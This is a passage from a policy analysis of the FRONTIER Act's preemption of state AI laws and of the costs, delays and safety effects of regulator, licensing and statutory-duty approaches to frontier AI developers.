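For three years, the June draft would have stopped states from regulating how developers build models. Both the freeze and the new federal duties would then have expired unless Congress renewed them. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July bill has no time limit but is narrower. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate how people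 use AI, and protect children.

Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it may not fully cover all of them. A court could read "new" to mean that existing duties still apply. The three areas don't include whistleblower protection, so California's would probably survive. They don't include a duty of care either, so a state could arguably still require developers to take reasonable care, the part of SB 1047 that developers opposed most strongly.

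Timing is a more practical problem. Suppose the president had signed the July bill on March 1, 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | States can no longer enforce the displaced duties |
| August 28, 2027 | Federal rules on frameworks and IVOs are due |
| March 1, 2028 | Developers must have a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor |
| March 1, 2029 | The largest developers must have an IVO, if the first license came a year earlier |

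For a year, no law in the United States would require a developer to have a safety framework, and Illinois's first audits would never happen. In a statement on Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Developers would then only have to spend another year complying with laws they already follow.

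ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected to preemption and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The complaint about whistleblowers is slightly too strong, because any member of the public could report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. But the July bill dropped the June draft's protection against dismissal, so an employee who reported an incident this way could lose their job for it.

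The industry objects to the cost of inconsistent state rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, wants one standard for all 50 states and says the current inconsistency hurts small businesses most. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that CCIA's economist estimated the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 by preempting state AI laws. Nearly all of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so it is weak evidence about a bill for a handful of frontier developers. The three state laws share most of their definitions, so there is little inconsistency among them.

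### Where the bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it went to two House committees. A month later, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and, because of the Hugging Face breach, new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

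Then Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

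A floor would change the bargain considerably, because developers would take on the federal checks and still have to follow the strictest state's law. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one. A state might give developers 15 days to report an incident, while the federal bill gives them 72 hours, but count many more events as incidents. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming an official to compare the laws one duty at a time.

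The new House leadership seems to favor a federal floor, meaning minimum standards that states can exceed. Ted Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act and will hold the Democrats' fourth-highest House post from January, would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and his administration has been trying to weaken state AI laws and helped defeat a Republican's safety bill in Utah.

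Any bill that this Congress does not pass by early January will have to start again in the next one. At a panel on December 1, neither Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If they are right, Illinois's audits will begin before any federal ones.

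## What each design costs in innovation and gains in safety

Audits, licenses and safety reports all take up staff time, and some also delay releases. The three designs differ more in how long they delay a release than in how much staff time they require.

### One release under three designs

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in 28 days, and today its testers find that the model can discover serious flaws in widely used software without human help. The developer's own safety framework requires such a model to have a filter against hacking requests, which will take 42 days to build. If the developer follows its framework, it will launch two weeks late even without any law.

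With a principles-based regulator, the developer owes its supervisors relevant information, so it should report the test results within days. It still decides when to launch, but knows the regulator can restrict the model afterward. If the examiners want a week to try to break the finished filter, the launch moves to day 49. If the developer stays silent, an examiner may find the results on a routine visit. If that doesn't happen, the model launches on day 28, and the regulator can act only once it finds out.

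Under licensing, the developer has to amend its application, and the authority decides whether to approve it. Suppose the authority has 60 days to rule once it has all the evidence. The filter is finished on day 42, so the launch could be as late as day 102. A developer that hides the finding might get its license weeks earlier, so the authority has a strong reason to run its own tests.

Under duties like California's, the developer does not have to tell any official about the finding before launch, because it is not an incident and so does not trigger the reporting deadlines. The developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by launch day, and outsiders may learn of the finding only then. The law holds the developer to its framework, so it should wait for the filter. But it could instead weaken the framework, launch on day 28 and publish the change up to 30 days later.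 New York might close part of this gap, since its new AI office can consider extra reporting requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

| | Principles-based regulator | Licensing | Statutory duties, as in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the finding | The regulator's examiners | The licensing authority | The public, if the developer's report covers it |
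| When | Within days | When the developer amends its application | By launch day |
| Who decides on the launch | The developer, but the regulator can restrict the model | The authority | The developer |
| Launch | Day 49 | As late as day 102 | Day 42, or day 28 with a weaker framework |
| If the developer stays silent | It breaks its duty to inform, and examiners may find out | It may get a license that it later loses | It risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation if the state finds out |

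The launch would not have to wait for officials in the EU either, because Europe has no check before release, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Officials might still discover the model's ability themselves. A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU's cybersecurity agency has access to most of the leading models and tests them, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

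OpenAI faced a similar situation in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. The launch slipped by several weeks while OpenAI rebuilt its safety tools after the Hugging Face breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI limited the model's hacking abilities to a small group of trusted defenders, and ordinary subscribers got the model after some enterprise customers. No official had to approve the launch. Astra is a useful baseline because a careful developer may hold back a dangerous model for weeks anyway, so only delay beyond that should be attributed to regulation.

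### What compliance costs developers

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what the European rules would cost a developer for one model, including internal tests, an outside evaluation and documentation. For the smallest model, it assumes five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, and it allows for the developer failing the first outside evaluation and needing a second.

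| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These figures are rough. They should be too high for the final Act, because The Future Society costed a stricter draft from the European Parliament. But its estimate predates the code of practice, which includes incident reports and six-monthly updates. The Future Society also counted the full price of the chips as investment in one model, although developers can reuse them. This makes compliance a smaller share of the investment. Even if the true share were ten times as high, compliance would cost 0.7 percent of the investment in the largest model.

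When the Biden administration proposed that developers report to the Commerce Department every quarter, it estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each (Rinehart, 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). At $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists assume for a lawyer, that is about $33,000 a year per company. Three trade groups said the estimate was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500.

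Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three chatbots to estimate the hours for the first year. Their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140, which is a weak check. Official estimates have a poor record too. A congressional watchdog reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. But even $815,500 is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

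Much larger figures for the cost of AI regulation are usually for rules other than frontier laws. Rinehart's own totals run into billions of dollars, but they come from California privacy rules that could apply to more than 52,000 businesses, whereas a frontier law covers a handful.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. The Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and then $2 million a year, mainly for eight staff. These figures were for the July 2025 draft, which still included audits and sent incident reports to the Attorney General. A second state's law should add fairly little to developers' costs if its requirements are the same, and Morrison Foerster expects New York's move toward California's definitions to make compliance easier.

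Delay can cost a developer far more than any of this. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra €2 billion a year:

€2 billion ÷ 365 ≈ €5.5 million a day

One day's delay would then cost almost four times the €1.4 million compliance bill, and a 60-day license review would cost about €330 million. The real loss would be smaller, because some customers would keep paying for the older model. But an estimate based only on staff hours will greatly understate the cost of licensing.

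### What waiting costs users

Users also lose from a delay, and compliance estimates leave out their losses. If 5 million people would each gain €1 a day by switching from the best model they have to the new one, a 60-day delay costs them €300 million, nearly as much as it costs the developer in the example.

The best evidence on real delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Ritchie and colleagues wrote their proposal for a British regulator. The paper covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US releases, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the models in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26 percent of its models in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

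GovAI tentatively blames regulation, mainly data protection law, for 56 of the 68 cases it found. Companies were unsure whether they could train models on personal data, and had more trouble with images, audio and live video than with text. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to tougher enforcement and slower guidance. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, also blames how the EU applies its data protection law, because countries interpret it in contradictory ways.

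Under principles-based regulation, a broad law can delay products without banning them if companies cannot find out what it means. A single regulator would avoid much of that delay if it answered questions quickly, but would probably add to it if it took a year to publish guidance.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. This offers limited reassurance, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

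Most users also lost less than the percentages suggest. British users never had to wait for the highest-ranked model. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was ranked first, but programmers there could build on it from the day it launched in America. From January to May 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

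More recent news is worse for Europeans. In October, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported that Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. The AI Act is not necessarily responsible, because the EU also has laws on data protection and interoperability, and the report does not say how much each contributed. In January 2025, a commentary in Fortune (2025) complained that OpenAI's video tool Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK. At the time, Britain had no AI law and the EU's duties on general-purpose models had not begun.

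### New firms

The Future Society's figures support the worry that regulation favors large companies. Between the smallest and largest models in its table, investment rises about 33-fold but compliance costs rise only 70 percent. Most of the compliance cost is fixed, so it is a greater burden for smaller developers.

The amounts are still too small to keep out a company that can spend €234 million on a model. For a start-up, the wait for a license is a more serious barrier.

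Regulating the developer may help small companies that build on its models. Ritchie argues that a government can ask the frontier companies once to make their models hard to jailbreak, or it can ask thousands of their customers, who have neither the expertise nor the means to do it. If five developers each spent 2,000 hours on the problem, instead of 5,000 customers each spending 50, the total would fall from 250,000 hours to 10,000. The saving would be smaller in practice, because a company that uses a model to screen patients, for example, would still have to check that it works for that purpose.

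Cooperation between the leading companies could harm competition more than compliance costs would. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that frontier developers could agree on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that this could look like "moat digging". His concern is reasonable because companies that agree on how fast to improve their products can also use the agreement to slow a challenger. A regulator that set the standards itself would remove the need for an exemption.

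### Chinese open-weight models

RANE argued in June 2026 that the US government, by restricting its own companies' models that year, risked slowing American innovation and handing Chinese rivals a victory. This objection is strongest when a foreign developer publishes model files that anyone can download. Suppose an American model is 21 days into a 60-day license review when a Chinese developer publishes the files of an equally capable one. For the remaining 39 days, attackers can use the Chinese model, while the review keeps the American one from companies that want to repair their software.

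This concern is realistic because, by Anthropic's account, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that led to the shutdown of Fable 5. A review can still be useful if the American model is several months ahead, since it can give defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds before attackers have anything as good. A licensing authority could shorten its review once a comparable model is freely available.

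A law can also apply to foreign developers. The European Commission's information requests in August also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The EU's duties on systemic risk cover open models too. Enforcement is likely to be uneven, though, because a company with European offices and customers has much more to lose from a fine than one that gives its model away from Hangzhou.

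### Whether companies leave

British ministers fear that AI regulation would drive frontier developers out of a market of Britain's size. None seems to have left for that reason so far, but Britain has not yet imposed any such regulation on them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both took larger offices in London in 2026, and big technology companies have leased more than a million square feet there since the start of 2025, according to NDTV's *US AI Giants Like Anthropic And OpenAI Are Opening Offices In London*. A property executive quoted in the article says talent is the main reason. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that the expansion is squeezing local start-ups.

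Projects have stalled for other reasons. OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a plan for AI infrastructure, partly because industrial energy in Britain costs four times as much as in Texas, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*. Synthesia, a British AI company, is opening offices in mainland Europe partly because of British visa fees and slow hiring. It has to follow the EU's AI Act to sell there anyway, so being based in a less regulated country saves it little.

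But the same article reports that British technology start-ups raised more than $14.5 billion in venture capital in the first part of 2026, more than those in all other major European markets combined. A researcher at the Tony Blair Institute calls the country's AI boom a "Brexit dividend". Light regulation may have contributed, though London already had DeepMind and a large financial sector before the AI Act existed.

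A company could also keep its London offices and stop selling its best models in Britain, though a modest compliance bill is unlikely to exceed the profit from British customers. A slow licensing process is a greater threat to the availability of models in Britain, and companies would most likely respond by launching later there, much as Meta has done in the EU.

Avoiding regulation has not guaranteed access either. British users lost access to Fable 5 in June because of an American order. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

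Some people argue that Britain should want every model it can get, because a dangerous foreign model could be used to start a pandemic even if Britain had banned it, and a British laboratory with the same model might find a cure. Ritchie sees some merit in this but replies that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one, so access may not help much and could also arm attackers at home. This reply works for biology but is weaker for software flaws, because a defender who gets the model first can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it.

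### How weak regulation can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that a safety rule can make a product less safe. Their model has a general developer, which builds an AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a use such as medicine. The order of events is:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
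2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The general developer decides how much to spend on safety.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, and they sell the product.

In their simplest example, the general developer can bring the model to safety level g at a cost of g². The specialist can raise it to a final level s at a cost of (s − g)², and the product earns revenue equal to s. If the companies split this equally,

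developer's profit = s/2 − g²

specialist's profit = s/2 − (s − g)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety and stops there, because adding more would cost it more than it earned. The product's total safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49 and sets no requirement for the general developer. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway, and the rule lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.49. The specialist spends 0.2401 to comply and earns 0.245, so it barely breaks even. The developer also earns 0.245 but spends nothing on safety.

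That drop is tiny, but other minimums reduce safety more. With this equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 becomes the product's level of safety, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing. One above 0.50 makes the product safer, but above 2 the companies can no longer make money and abandon it.

Regulating both companies gives a much better result. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise between them could not have achieved this, because once the developer had spent its share, the specialist would profit more by stopping at 0.75. The rule lets each rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

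They prove that a weak minimum for the specialist alone can backfire for any split in which both companies get some revenue. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each further improvement in safety costs more than the last. The proof uses squared costs.
- Safer products earn more, and the companies share that revenue.
- The general developer moves first and knows what the specialist must do.
- The specialist can make up for whatever safety the developer leaves out.
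- Penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule.

The fourth assumption fits some dangers badly. A specialist that makes medical software can check the software's answers about dosage, but it can't remove the underlying model's knowledge of how to build a pathogen. Frontier developers also sell directly to the public, with no specialist in between to do the work.

The paper's proof concerns weak rules on specialists alone, so it is an argument against the use-only approach that Britain chose in 2022. It doesn't show that a weak law on developers, such as SB 53, makes anyone less safe, though the title could easily mislead a legislator into thinking so. The result is theoretical, and the paper has no data on how companies have behaved.

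### Whether any design has made developers safer

There is no evidence on how a principles-based regulator would affect innovation or safety, because no country has set one up for frontier AI. There is also no direct evidence on the effects of full licensing. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards within three weeks, so government pressure changed its behavior. But if other models could find the same flaws, it is doubtful that the public became safer.

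Statutory duties have a longer record, but it is hard to interpret. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that became law matched what the industry was already doing. Such a law is unlikely to change much when it takes effect. It could still stop companies from abandoning good practices, though SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

SB 53 may have contributed to the delay of the Astra launch, because it holds OpenAI to its own framework, but The Free Press Journal attributes the delay to the Hugging Face breach. According to Fladgate, OpenAI also canceled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns, although no official was responsible for approving the release. Mark Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. These two decisions fit that view,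 but the summer's break-ins happened under the same incentives.

The clearest effect of the laws so far is that governments know more. The EU's information requests and California's subpoena both gave officials more information than the companies had volunteered. Better information could lead to safer practice, but nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison showing that it has.

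Researchers would find it difficult to compare regulated developers with similar unregulated ones, because the laws apply to nearly every frontier developer at once. They would do better to track practices that they can measure before and after a law, such as how many days outside testers get with a model before release. Counting incidents would not help much, because a new reporting duty raises the count even if nothing has become more dangerous.

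### Trust and adoption

Regulation might also help innovation, if people use AI more when they trust it. Ritchie makes this case for Britain, where in every region more people are concerned about AI than excited about it, by 27 points in London and 67 in the East of England. In one poll, independent regulators had a net favorability of +26 and AI companies −24. In another, 89 percent wanted an independent AI regulator. Even among the 16 percent of respondents most hopeful about AI, 79 percent wanted stronger laws.

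These polls are good evidence that regulation would be popular, but much weaker evidence that it would increase AI use, because people can want a regulator and still use a chatbot every day without one. To test the claim, researchers would have to check whether adoption rose after a regulator started work, and by more than in similar countries. The opposite claim is no better supported, since CCIA assumed in its estimate that removing state AI laws would raise adoption.

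The trust argument is more convincing for organizations than for individuals. A hospital cannot check a frontier model for hidden dangers, and its managers may hesitate to buy one if they will take the blame when something goes wrong. An outside judgment that they could rely on would make the decision easier. A license or an adequacy assessment serves that purpose better than a published framework, which gives the hospital only the developer's promises.

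Ritchie also compares AI with British banking before 2008, when light supervision looked good for growth until the banks failed. But Britain had a banking regulator then, and customers still lost trust in Northern Rock. A regulator that approved a model shortly before a disaster could make hospitals and the public warier of AI than they are now.
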